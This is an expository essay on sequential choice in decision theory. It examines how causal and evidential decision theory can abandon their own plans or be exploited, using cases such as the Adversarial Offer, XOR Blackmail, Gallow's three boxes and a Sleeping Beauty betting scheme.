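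A drawback of this reply is that it makes timing matter by itself. If the agent took the boxes and placed the bet at the same moment, it would control both acts, and CDT would rule out the two plans that include a bet on "right". When the bet comes a minute later, CDT requires a bet on "right", even though the agent has learned nothing about the world in the meantime and wants the same things. Schwarz finds this strange, but thinks the hypothetical choice among plans is misleading because it gives the agent control it doesn't have.

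In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer changes the amounts so that the agent can end up with a guaranteed loss. The transparent box now holds $10, and the closed box holds $50 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and a debt of $50 if not. The bets are as before. "Take one, bet wrong" always gains $25, and "take both, bet right" always loses $15. Suppose the agent thinks the two forecasts are equally likely and knows it will bet on "right". It then takes both boxes, because taking one leads to $75 or −$125, an average of −$25, while taking both leads to −$15.

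Spencer presents this as a game between an earlier self that takes the boxes and a later self that bets. With a 90% accurate predictor, the selves value the four plans as follows, with the earlier self's value first:

| | Later self bets "right" | Later self bets "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self takes one | −$25, $55 | $25, $25 |
| Earlier self takes both | −$15, −$15 | $35, −$45 |

The earlier self prefers taking both, whatever its successor does, and the later self prefers betting on "right", whatever its predecessor did. They each lose $15 when they could each have gained $25, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Spencer concludes that both choices are rational.

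The two selves want the same money but have different beliefs about the closed box. The earlier self gives the debt a probability of 50%. The later self gives it 90%, because it knows that it took both boxes and that the predictor usually foresees this. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed attributes the loss to this change in belief. When a CDT agent considers an act, it ignores what the act would indicate about things it cannot affect, but once it has acted, it uses that evidence in its next decision. Ahmed rejects the underlying idea that agents have a special perspective on their own acts from which connections visible to any observer don't count.

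### Acts that still look best

Spencer's agent keeps its even odds while it deliberates. Yet an agent that is about to take both boxes has evidence that the predictor foresaw this, and many causal decision theorists think the agent should use that evidence before it acts. They require an act to be ratifiable, meaning that the act still looks best by CDT's standard once the agent is certain it will perform it.

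In Spencer's version, taking one box and taking both are each ratifiable. An agent that is certain to take one expects $55, and would expect −$15 from taking both. An agent that is certain to take both expects −$15, and would expect −$105 from taking one. Schwarz distinguishes two forms of CDT that treat such cases differently. Permissive CDT allows any ratifiable act. Best-equilibrium CDT, which Schwarz favours, allows only the ratifiable act with the highest expected utility given that the agent chooses it. A best-equilibrium agent would take one box here, expecting $55, and would avoid the sure loss. In Newcomb Insurance, it would take one box and bet on "right", expecting nearly $125 if the predictor were almost infallible, though "take both, bet wrong" would still beat its plan by $50.

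If the agent had to choose among the four complete plans in Newcomb Insurance, none would be ratifiable. An agent certain of "take one, bet right" would expect the predictor to have forecast one-boxing, so it would prefer "take both, bet wrong", which would then pay $175. An agent certain of "take both, bet wrong" would expect a forecast of two-boxing, so it would prefer "take one, bet wrong", which would then pay $75. But an agent certain of "take one, bet wrong" would expect a forecast of one-boxing and prefer "take both, bet wrong" again. "Take both, bet right" isn't ratifiable because another plan dominates it.

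Schwarz concludes that the agent can only remain undecided about the plan. No plan in Newcomb Insurance is choosable, so strictly speaking the case does not contain a plan that is choosable but not implementable. He calls this a lucky coincidence, since adding a coin to the case is enough to create such a plan.

Neal doubts that anyone could set up Newcomb Insurance by ordinary means. An agent that compares whole plans will keep changing its mind until time runs out, so its final choice will be practically random. A predictor that cannot foresee that choice will be right only about half the time, but the bet on "right" requires 75% accuracy. To do better, the predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts in detail. Neal argues that the agent then could not tell whether it was the original or the simulation, and that CDT would recommend "take one, bet right", since the agent's choice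 might determine the forecast. However, an agent that works backward from the bet reaches a stable decision, as Neal acknowledges, so the objection is weaker for such agents.

### Two boxes for sale

In Newcomb Insurance, the agent still expects to make money. Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer makes a CDT agent lose money, on average, to a seller whose offer it could decline. The seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to buy. Both believe her prediction is accurate with probability 0.75, and the buyer cannot randomise in a way the seller can't predict.

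Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller forecast a purchase of box 1 and of box 2, and let *p*₀ be the probability that she forecast no purchase. The three add up to 1. Each box contains money unless she expected the buyer to buy it:

P(money in box 1) = *p*₀ + *p*₂

P(money in box 2) = *p*₀ + *p*₁

These probabilities sum to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1, so at least one box has a 50% chance or better of containing $3. Since the buyer's act cannot change what is inside, CDT values that box at $1.50 or more. The box costs $1, so CDT recommends buying it, for an apparent gain of at least 50 cents.

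But whichever box the buyer buys, the seller probably predicted that choice. The box contains $3 only 25% of the time, so on average its contents are worth 75 cents and the buyer loses 25 cents. The buyer will agree with this calculation as soon as it has paid, because it can then treat its purchase as evidence of what the seller predicted. An agent that follows EDT does the same calculation before choosing and buys nothing.

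The seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. Suppose her predictions of which of the two boxes the buyer will buy are right 55% of the time, and she puts $2.10 in the other box. The buyer must still value at least one box at $1.05 or more. But the box it buys contains money only 45% of the time and is worth 94.5 cents on average, so at a price of $1 the seller makes an average of 5.5 cents a sale.

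Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier choice that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. The buyer can't commit on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday. It knows that if the sale goes ahead, it will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays the 20 cents. It could have kept its money by refusing the offer on Monday and the boxes on Tuesday.

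On Monday, a buyer that follows CDT treats Tuesday's purchase like any other uncertain event, and so as good evidence about the seller's forecast. On Tuesday, the buyer disregards that evidence because the purchase is now the act it is choosing. The seller filled the boxes before either choice, so nothing that happens between the two days explains the change. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that an agent following EDT on Monday would pay too if it knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday.

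If a seller sold the buyer a box and then charged a small fee for a refund, a sophisticated buyer would foresee the refund and might not buy at all. *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a blog post by Abram Demski, avoids this problem by having the later offer made regardless of what the agent does first. An agent must go to one of two cities, and Death is waiting in the one he predicted it would choose. As the agent chooses, it can make a side bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if it survives. It thinks it has an even chance of surviving in either city, so it values the bet at 1.5.

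Immediately after the agent chooses, a bookmaker offers it half a unit if it agrees to pay 3 units should it survive. The agent now expects to die, so it accepts. The 3 units it would owe cancel the 3 it would win from the first bet, so it loses half a unit overall. Foreseeing the second offer doesn't prevent this loss, because while choosing, the agent still thinks it has an even chance of surviving. If it knows it will accept the second offer, it expects to lose half a unit if it makes the first bet and a whole unit if it doesn't, so it still makes the first bet. Demski later replaced this argument with a revised one.

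### Reasons not to buy

None of the buyer's options in the Adversarial Offer is ratifiable. If the buyer is certain that it will buy box 1, then box 2 probably contains the money and looks like the better purchase, and the reverse holds if it is certain that it will buy box 2. If it is certain that it will buy neither, the seller has probably filled both, so buying either one looks better than buying nothing.

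In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends buying a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer apply the theory to the probabilities the buyer has before it deliberates, but Schwarz thinks an act must maximise expected utility when the agent chooses it. On this view, the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller cannot predict how its indecision will end, each box has an even chance of containing $3, so the buyer will gain 50 cents on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

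If the seller can foresee even this, no state of mind is stable. Schwarz thinks buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, but he could also accept that rationality gives no guidance here. An agent that thought it would buy a box anyway could then reasonably pay 20 cents on Monday to prevent the purchase. On this view CDT is not responsible for the loss, but it also gives the buyer no advice on Tuesday about a simple purchase.

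A buyer with imprecise probabilities would decline both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that settling on exact values of *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ may be unrealistic. The buyer might instead consider a set of probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and value each act by its lowest expected value across the set. If each box has only a 25% chance of holding money in its worst case, buying either one is worth −25 cents, while buying nothing is worth zero. The same agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is worth $1,000 more on every distribution.

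Borchert discusses imprecise probabilities using a similar case and thinks the considerations extend to the Adversarial Offer. The suggestion saves the buyer's money without giving up two-boxing. But an agent using worst-case reasoning also changed its bet in Siniscalchi's version of Ellsberg's urn, which has no predictor, so adopting this reasoning may only move the inconsistency to other problems.

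### Paying to change boxes

Neither reply helps with a case from Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*. An agent picks one of three boxes, and may then have a chance to exchange it. The contents depend on which box a predictor expected it to end up with:

| Predictor forecast | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

Whichever box the agent ends up with, there is an 80% chance that the predictor forecast that box and a 10% chance for each of the other two. Suppose the agent picks A. Someone then offers to swap A for B at a price of $60, and C is no longer available. Let *a* be the agent's probability that it will keep A.

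Box A holds $100 if the predictor forecast C, which has a probability of 0.1. It holds a bill for $100 if the predictor forecast B, which has a probability of 0.1*a* + 0.8(1 − *a*), or 0.8 − 0.7*a*. The value of box B follows in the same way:

Keeping A: $10 − ($80 − $70*a*) = $70*a* − $70

Paying for B: $70*a* − $60

Paying is worth $10 more than keeping A, whatever *a* is. If the agent is certain to keep A, then B probably contains $100. If it is certain to exchange, A probably contains a bill for $100 and B contains nothing. Paying is therefore the only ratifiable act. It is also the best act under worst-case reasoning, because the $10 advantage holds on every distribution.

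The box the agent ends up with is worth nothing on average, so the agent loses $60. It could have picked B first and kept the $60. Knowing about the offer in advance doesn't help, because the agent would get a similar offer to exchange B for C or C for A.

The agent would pay to face the same options in a different order. When only two boxes are available, CDT prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. If the agent must first decide whether to take A, it expects to choose C from the remaining pair, so it takes A. If it must first decide whether to take B, it expects to choose A later, so it takes B. It will pay $60 to decide about B first, because it then gets B instead of A.

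Gallow doesn't think this loss can be explained in the way two-boxers' smaller winnings usually are, by saying that the predictor gave the agent less money to choose from. An agent that refuses to pay for an exchange breaks even in exactly the same circumstances. He accepts the loss as an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons", in which each temporal part of the agent acts rationally but cannot bind the others, just as individually sensible choices can ruin a shared pasture.

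Schwarz agrees with Gallow that a sequence of rational choices can turn out badly, but rejects Gallow's comparison. Schwarz argues that no such tragedy can arise among people who care only about the total good, and that the agent is like them because it cares only about its total payoff at both stages. Spencer's game suggests that shared aims are not enough to prevent the problem. The player's two selves both want as much money as possible, but they still end up in a prisoner's dilemma because their beliefs differ.

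Schwarz's explanation is that the setup favours followers of EDT. If the predictor expects an agent to pick A and exchange it, A contains a bill for $100 and B contains nothing. If it expects the agent to pick A and keep it, A contains nothing and B contains $100. The CDT agent therefore faces the worse pair at the second stage, through no fault of its own. But the three boxes together contain the same amounts in either case, which limits how much of the $60 one can attribute to the setup.

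### A guaranteed forty dollars

Spencer's main argument against CDT relies on his Guaranteed Principle, that a rational agent always strictly prefers facing a decision that guarantees a sum to facing one that forces a smaller sum. A decision guarantees a sum if the agent knows that some particular option in it would yield that sum, and it forces a sum if every option would. The principle is motivated by the idea that extra options can't hurt a perfectly rational agent. An agent that expects to choose badly might have reason to avoid extra options, but the principle doesn't apply to such agents.

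He applies it to a case called the Frustrater, which he had devised with Ian Wells. An agent can take an envelope containing $40, or one of two closed boxes, A and B, which contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor has put the $100 in box B if the predictor expected the agent to take A, and in box A if the predictor expected the agent to take B. If the predictor expected the agent to take the envelope, each box contains $50. The expected values CDT assigns to the two boxes must add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more. A CDT agent therefore never takes the envelope and almost always gets an empty box.

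Spencer then lets the agent choose between two rooms. Room 1 contains $35, and in room 2 the agent will face the Frustrater. If the agent knows that it follows CDT and thinks the Frustrater is almost infallible, it expects to leave room 2 with close to nothing. In a less extreme case, Spencer gives each box a 40% chance of holding the full $100, with a 20% chance that they hold $50 each. When one box holds everything, the agent has a 20% chance of picking it. Room 2 is then worth 0.8 × 0.2 × $100 + 0.2 × $50 = $26, which is still less than $35.

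So the agent chooses $35 when it could have entered room 2 and taken the $40 envelope, which violates the Guaranteed Principle. Spencer thinks the agent's mistake is its disposition to choose a box in room 2. The agent is sensible to choose room 1, since this protects it from that disposition, but a rational agent would never need such protection.

Treating the choice as a game between selves excused the agent in Spencer's insurance case, but it does not excuse the agent here. If the agent thinks the boxes are equally likely to hold the $100, both selves value taking either box at $50 and taking the envelope at $40. They agree that every plan involving room 2 is better than $35, so a conflict between them cannot explain why the agent chooses room 1. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, also blames the different ways CDT values present and future acts. He offers a version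 of CDT that removes this difference and gets this case right, but shows that it still violates the Guaranteed Principle in other cases.

Spencer concedes that people who reject dominance arguments for two-boxing might reject the principle on similar grounds, but causal decision theorists cannot easily do so. They could instead adopt imprecise probabilities. If each box is probably empty on some distribution in the agent's set, its lowest expected value is close to zero, so an agent who compares options by their lowest expected values takes the envelope.

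Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* produces a similar result without a second room. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000, and the other is empty. The agent can take a box now, or take a free $1,000 and choose a box in five minutes. A predictor has already used a brain scan to forecast which box the agent will end up with, and has put the million in the other one. If the agent chooses now, CDT values at least one box at $500,000 or more. If the agent waits, it expects to end up with an empty box and $1,000. It therefore turns down the $1,000 and takes a box now, which will probably be empty too.

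### When a plan survives its own first step

CDT agents do not abandon every plan involving a predictor. Schwarz proves that, on permissive CDT, the rest of a choosable plan always stays choosable, as the continuation principle requires. Suppose an agent is certain it will follow a plan and, given that certainty, the plan looks best. After the first step, if the agent is certain it will finish the plan, its relevant beliefs are unchanged. The remaining alternatives all share that first step, and the agent has already compared its plan with them, so the rest of the plan must still look best. The proof assumes that acting differently later would not change the earlier acts.

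Best-equilibrium CDT violates the principle, as Schwarz shows with a case called Two Buttons. The agent can press or leave one button, and then press or leave another. A predictor that the agent regards as infallible has wired them according to its forecast:

| Plan | Predictor forecast "first button only" | Predictor forecast anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | $12 | $10 |
| Press the first only | $12 | $0 |
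| Press the second only | $12 | $0 |
| Press neither | $15 | $0 |

Pressing both buttons is the only ratifiable plan, and it pays $10. An agent certain to press only the first button would expect $12, but would see that pressing neither pays $15. An agent certain to press only the second button, or neither, would expect $0 and would prefer to press both.

Suppose the agent has pressed the first button. Pressing the second is still ratifiable and brings $10, but leaving it alone is now ratifiable too. An agent that is certain to leave it alone expects $12, and pressing it would also pay $12. An alternative worth $15 made this plan unratifiable earlier, but that alternative is no longer available because the agent has already pressed a button. Under best-equilibrium CDT, the agent takes the $12 option and abandons its plan to press both buttons. Permissive CDT would have allowed it to continue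 with the plan.

Unlike the buyer who pays on Monday, this agent expects to benefit from changing its mind. Schwarz shows that when an agent following best-equilibrium CDT could choose a plan but could not carry it out, the reason is normally that control over the whole sequence of choices would be evidence that the predictor had provided worse options. The possible exceptions are cases where the agent cannot tell how its later self would choose between equally good acts.

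In a comment on Schwarz's proof, Gallow suggested that the three boxes were a counterexample even to permissive CDT. Before the agent picks a box, any plan to pay for an exchange is worse than a plan to pick the final box at the start and keep it. Once the agent has picked a box, though, CDT requires it to pay for an exchange. Schwarz replied that no plan in the case is choosable. An agent that was certain to pick A and keep it would prefer to pick B, and the same goes for the other boxes. The agent can therefore only be undecided and end up carrying out one of the plans without having chosen it. Gallow then restated the principle so that it also covered plans an agent is permitted to carry out in this way, and Schwarz agreed that this version appears to fail.

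## Where evidential decision theory departs from its earlier plan

An EDT agent keeps its money in the Adversarial Offer because it counts all its acts as evidence, including the one it is about to perform. After taking the first step of a plan, it therefore never re-ranks the plans that share that step unless it learns something new. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021) explain in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice* that the agent already took the step's significance into account when it compared the plans.

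When a predictor is involved, an agent's plan may be evidence about what the agent will later learn. Once the agent has learned it, the plan gives no further evidence about it, and the agent may no longer have a reason to follow the plan.

### Seeing inside both boxes

In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends one-boxing both before and after the prediction. Gibbard and Harper also described a version in which both boxes are transparent. Before the agent looks, its plan is still evidence about what it will see, so a plan to take one box whatever it sees is worth $990,000 and a plan to take both is worth $11,000, as in the ordinary problem. The agent would therefore pay to bind itself to the first plan.

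Once the agent has looked in the box, EDT recommends taking both boxes whatever it sees. If the million is there, taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if the box is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. The predictor foresees this choice, so the agent will nearly always find the box empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer think EDT can defend this change of advice much as CDT defends its own change in the ordinary problem, because the agent loses its "evidential control" over the box when it sees the contents. They list other problems that expose EDT in a similar way, including Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a traveller no longer has reason to pay for a rescue after being rescued.

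An EDT agent that can choose whether to look will pay to stay ignorant. In Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), experimenters will reveal what is in the closed box unless the agent gives them $1, and the predictor has foreseen both this choice and the later one. The agent knows it would take both boxes if it saw the contents, so it expects that the closed box would then be empty. If it stays ignorant, it will take only the closed box and probably get the million. It therefore pays the dollar, and would pay up to $979,000 if the predictor were 99% accurate. Isaacs and Levinstein consider this a fairly mild problem for EDT, because the fee at least prevents a later choice that the agent now thinks is a mistake.

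### A letter about termites

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein presented a case called XOR Blackmail in 2015, and it also appears in Levinstein and Soares (2020), *Cheating Death in Damascus*. A homeowner receives a letter from someone who is greedy but perfectly honest, and who is an excellent predictor. According to the letter, exactly one of two things is true (hence "XOR", short for "exclusive or"): the homeowner will pay the sender $1,000, or the house already has a terrible termite infestation. The sender did not put the termites there, so *blackmail* is a doubtful name for the case, as *Termite dilemma* acknowledges.

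The sender writes only when the statement is true, so the letter arrives if the house is sound and the owner will pay, or if it has termites and the owner will refuse. Suppose 1% of houses have termites, which cost $1,000,000 to deal with. After receiving the letter, an owner who follows EDT pays, because paying would mean the house is sound and the total loss is $1,000, while refusing would mean it has termites and the loss is $1,000,000.

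Before any letter arrives, the same owner would rank the two plans the other way round:

| Plan if the letter comes | Letter arrives | No letter | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99% chance, costs $1,000 | 1% chance, costs $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | 1% chance, costs $1,000,000 | 99% chance, costs nothing | $10,000 |

The plan to pay costs $990 more on average. Termites are present in 1% of houses under either plan, and planning to pay means owners of sound houses receive a demand for money. Once the letter has come, an owner following EDT compares only the two entries in the "Letter arrives" column. The letter had a 99% chance of arriving under the plan to pay and a 1% chance under the other plan, but this no longer affects the choice.

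The problem remains if the sender forecasts the owner's response correctly only 99% of the time. An owner who refuses to pay after receiving the letter then has a 50% chance of termites, while one who pays has a chance of about 0.01%. EDT still recommends paying, and the plan to pay still costs about $980 more than the plan to refuse.

CDT recommends refusing both before and after the letter arrives, since paying cannot remove termites or keep them away. Functional decision theory also recommends refusing. But some people think EDT is right to recommend paying. In an online discussion of *FDT in an evolutionary environment*, one commenter argued that the letter leaves only two of the four possible situations, "infested and won't pay" and "sound and will pay", which makes the choice obvious. This is a fair defence of paying once the letter has come, but it doesn't explain why the owner should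 be content to be someone who will pay, and the sender's income depends on such people.

### Bets with a foretold result

Frank Arntzenius proposed that rational people should not be able to foresee that they will regret their decisions. In *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007), he argues that EDT violates a version of this principle and standard CDT does not. His best-known example, which Schwarz discusses in *Why ain'cha rich?*, is a bet on a baseball game:

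| | Yankees win (90% chance) | Red Sox win (10% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | Win $1 | Lose $2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | Lose $1 | Win $2 |

A bet on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and a bet on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. But before the agent bets, a perfect predictor announces whether its bet will win or lose. If the agent hears that its bet will win, it expects to gain $1 on the Yankees or $2 on the Red Sox. If it hears that its bet will lose, it expects to lose $2 on the Yankees or $1 on the Red Sox. Under EDT, the agent bets on the Red Sox in both cases and loses an average of $0.70 a game. It knows this in advance, so it would rather bet before the announcement.

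CDT recommends betting on the Yankees, at least for an agent that is undecided when it hears the announcement and so still gives them a 90% chance of winning. But if the agent hears that it will lose and is certain that it will bet on the Yankees, it must conclude that the Red Sox will win, which makes betting on the Red Sox look better. The reverse holds if it is certain that it will bet on the Red Sox, so neither bet is ratifiable after that announcement.

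*Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* (Ahmed and Price 2011) objects that the example is subtly incoherent, for reasons related to Michael Dummett's work on when a belief in backward causation makes sense, and that Arntzenius averages the winnings over the wrong group of bets. In his 2014 book, Ahmed argued that what counts is what an agent can foresee from its evidence when it chooses. Among people who hear that they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox make $2 and those who bet on the Yankees make $1. Among people who hear that they will lose, the Red Sox bettors lose $1 less than the Yankees bettors. The Red Sox bettors do worse overall only because 90% of them hear that they will lose.

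Schwarz replies that grouping people by what they know when they choose already assumes EDT's standard for judging a decision. He thinks we should group them by the facts they cannot control, but admits he can't defend this without assuming CDT's standard. But the inconsistency remains under either grouping. Even if the Red Sox are the right choice after the announcement, an EDT agent prefers the Yankees beforehand and knows it will change its mind.

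### An opponent who reads the plan

In the baseball example, a predictor tells the agent something about its own bet. The news can also be an ordinary coin toss, as long as someone else has predicted how the agent will respond to it. Weatherson (2024) gives an example in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*. A player sees a fair coin land and says "up" or "down". An opponent who has not seen the coin then guesses how it landed, and gets a reward for being right. The opponent has already predicted, almost infallibly, what the player would say after heads and after tails. The player's payoffs are:

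| Coin | Player says | Opponent guesses heads | Opponent guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, the player should say "up". If the player also plans to say "up" after tails, the opponent learns nothing from the answer and has to guess at random, so the player makes (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127 on average. If the player plans to say "down" after tails, the answer reveals how the coin landed, and the player makes 40 or 44, for an average of 42. Before the toss, EDT therefore favours saying "up" in both cases.

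Suppose the coin lands tails. Saying "up" is evidence that the opponent expected it and will guess at random, so "up" is worth (40 + 28) ÷ 2 = 34. Saying "down" is evidence that the opponent expected that and will guess tails, so "down" is worth 44. EDT now recommends "down". The original plan protected a chance at the 400, but the player now knows that the coin did not land heads, so that chance no longer counts.

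Gallow's version of CDT recommends "up" after tails, so someone who follows it makes 127 on average. Weatherson doesn't count this in its favour. Someone who follows Gallow's theory keeps to the better plan here partly by luck, since neither that theory nor EDT gives any weight to the 400 once the coin has landed tails. If that payoff were below 60, the EDT player would do better on average.

### Beauties who bet twice

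An agent that loses its memory can give itself unreliable evidence. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) describes the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, she also wakes on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. "Halfers" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, and "thirders" think it should be 1/3. If she follows EDT, she also treats what she does on one awakening as evidence about what she does on the other.

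In 2015, Vincent Conitzer argued that a bookmaker can inflict a sure loss on a Beauty who follows EDT. To see how such a loss can arise, suppose Beauty wakes on both days, however the coin lands, and still forgets Monday. If it lands heads, she wakes in a white room one day and a black room the other, in random order. If it lands tails, she wakes in a grey room one day and, on the other, in a room that is equally likely to be white or black. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can take a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $30 on tails.

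Suppose she wakes in a white room. This was certain to happen at some point if the coin landed heads, and had an even chance if it landed tails, so heads now has a probability of 2/3. Halfers and thirders agree about this, because she never wakes in a white room twice. The bet on its own is worth 2/3 × $10 − 1/3 × $30, a loss of $3.33. But she would reason in the same way in a black room, so if she accepts here, she probably accepts there too. She would then win twice if the coin landed heads:

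Value of accepting = 2/3 × $20 − 1/3 × $30 = $3.33

She accepts. On Sunday, though, accepting looked like a bad plan, because it would win $20 or lose $30 with equal probability. The bookmaker can exploit this change in her evaluation by offering another bet on Sunday, which wins $28 on tails and loses $22 on heads. She values that bet at $3 whatever she will do later, so she takes it. With both bets, she loses $22 and wins $20 on heads, and wins $28 and loses $30 on tails. She ends up $2 poorer either way, even if she foresaw the later bets.

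The loss depends on Beauty treating her choice in a white room as evidence about her choice in a black one. It also requires a bookmaker, unlike a case from Isaacs and Levinstein. In that case, kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% if heads. When he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain he will make the same choice whenever he sees red.

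If John refuses to pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, he may be looking at a light that he rigged earlier, so red is weaker evidence. In one version of the case, the chance falls to about 87%. Under EDT, he should pay, though paying doesn't affect the coin and people who pay are tortured just as often as people who refuse. Before the first round, he would have thought torture 50% likely whether or not he planned to pay, so he would have planned to keep his money. Isaacs and Levinstein think this case is worse for EDT than XOR Blackmail, because it involves no exotic predictor and John's dollar only gets him evidence that torture is less likely.

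### Evidence from one act or from the whole plan

An agent that follows EDT through a sequence of choices has to settle how much of its future behaviour to count as evidence now. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) distinguish two answers in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. To predict what will happen next, the agent can use its history and its next act, or it can also use all the later acts that its plan prescribes:

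Next-act form: P(next outcome | history, next act)

Whole-plan form: P(next outcome | history, next act, later acts in the plan)

In both forms, the agent considers only plans that it would keep to. Everitt and colleagues apply the two forms to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the closed box before choosing. The predictor is 99% accurate, and deciding to look is not itself evidence about the contents.

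| Plan | Next-act form | Whole-plan form |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |

In the next-act form, an agent that decides to look gives the closed box an even chance of being full, because it doesn't count what it will do afterward. In the whole-plan form, a plan to look and take one box is strong evidence of a full box. But the agent wouldn't keep to this plan, since in either form it would take both boxes once it had seen the contents. In both forms, it therefore avoids looking. Counting the whole plan as evidence does not remove the inconsistency, because the agent still updates on what it sees.

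The next-act and whole-plan forms disagree in an example about a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent has a 50% chance of being infected. Seeing a doctor would cure the infection but reduce utility by 4 units, while untreated illness would reduce it by 10. If the agent stays at home, it may meet a kitten, which infected agents are more likely to pet. Under both forms, the agent should not pet the kitten, since petting would be a sign of infection. In the next-act form, staying at home has an expected utility of about −4.3, so the agent sees the doctor. In the whole-plan form, the intention not to pet a kitten is itself evidence of good health, so staying at home has an expected utility of about −3.5 and the agent doesn't see the doctor.

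That last figure depends on a quirk of the model. An agent that falls ill before meeting a kitten still makes a second choice, which affects nothing but still counts as evidence in the whole-plan form. If that choice were left out, staying at home would be worth about −5.1, and seeing the doctor would be the better option under both forms. The two forms do differ, but this example only weakly supports the claim that the difference changes behaviour.

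CDT has only one form. It treats an act as an intervention, which sets the act directly and cuts its links to whatever would normally have produced it. An act with those links cut is not evidence about anything that came before it. Everitt and colleagues prove that if *s* stands for the hidden facts about the world, CDT's prediction is the same whether the agent intervenes on its next act or on its whole plan:

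P(next outcome) = Σ P(*s* | history) × P(next outcome | *s*, history, next act)

The later acts drop out because they affect only later outcomes, whose probabilities sum to 1. This doesn't make CDT dynamically consistent, because the history includes the agent's past acts, which do count as evidence.

### What a plan says about the future

A plan is a set of conditionals, such as "if I hear that I will win, I bet on the Yankees". Huttegger and Rothfus show that whether EDT is dynamically consistent also depends on what these conditionals mean.

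The simplest reading of "if *A*, then *B*" is the material conditional, which is true whenever *A* is false or *B* is true. On this reading, the plan in the baseball example to bet on the Yankees after either announcement is equivalent to the statement "I bet on the Yankees". Its news value is 70 cents, while that of the corresponding plan for the Red Sox is −70 cents. The agent therefore plans to bet on the Yankees, but abandons the plan when it hears the announcement. Rothfus proved in 2020 that EDT is dynamically inconsistent on this reading.

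Huttegger and Rothfus prefer a reading based on the philosopher Richard Bradley's work. The agent evaluates each conditional by supposing that its "if" clause is in fact true, then adds up the results. In their example, someone with low self-esteem is considering what to do if a prestigious law firm offers them a job. This person thinks that if the firm does make an offer, the job is probably not as good as it seemed, so the plan should be to decline. Huttegger and Rothfus argue that a plan should say how to respond to news that actually arrives, and they prove that EDT is dynamically consistent in every decision tree if one reads plans this way.

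In the baseball example, however, the agent becomes consistent by planning to bet on the Red Sox from the start. That bet is better supposing the agent hears it will win, and also supposing it hears it will lose. The agent still loses 70 cents a game on average. A homeowner who evaluates plans this way will likewise plan to pay the termite letter. Both would still sign a binding contract to do the opposite if someone offered one in advance, because signing is itself an act that would be good news. The proof removes the conflict between the agent's plan and its later choice, but a conflict remains between its plan and what it would bind itself to do.

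The problem may extend beyond EDT and CDT. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that the assumptions about belief that make these two theories inconsistent do the same to every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates.

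## Whether being exploitable shows irrationality

An agent that abandons its own plans can lose money to someone who foresees it, and critics of CDT and EDT often treat this as proof that the agent is irrational. The argument has four premises:

1. A dynamically inconsistent agent will accept some series of offers that together guarantee it a loss.
2. Another agent could make those offers and would gain by making them.
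3. The agent could have avoided the loss with the options it had.
4. It is irrational to accept a sure loss voluntarily when one could have avoided it.

If all four are true, a theory that makes its followers dynamically inconsistent also makes them irrational. The argument works well against the naive agent that paid the discounting trader twice because it failed to forecast its own behaviour. Sophisticated followers of CDT and EDT don't make this mistake, so defenders of those theories can say more against the argument.

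### Seeing the loss coming

An agent that foresees a series of bad trades may refuse the first one. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, attributes this objection to Patrick Maher, who thought a decision maker would "see the dutch book coming" and decline to bet. Skyrms disputes the objection, but it defeats the simplest way of turning the Adversarial Offer into a sure loss. Suppose the seller sells a box for $1 and then offers to buy it back for 90 cents. Once the buyer has paid, it thinks the box is worth only 75 cents, so it accepts and is certain to lose 10 cents. But a buyer that looks ahead knows it would sell the box back at a 10-cent loss, so it declines to buy.

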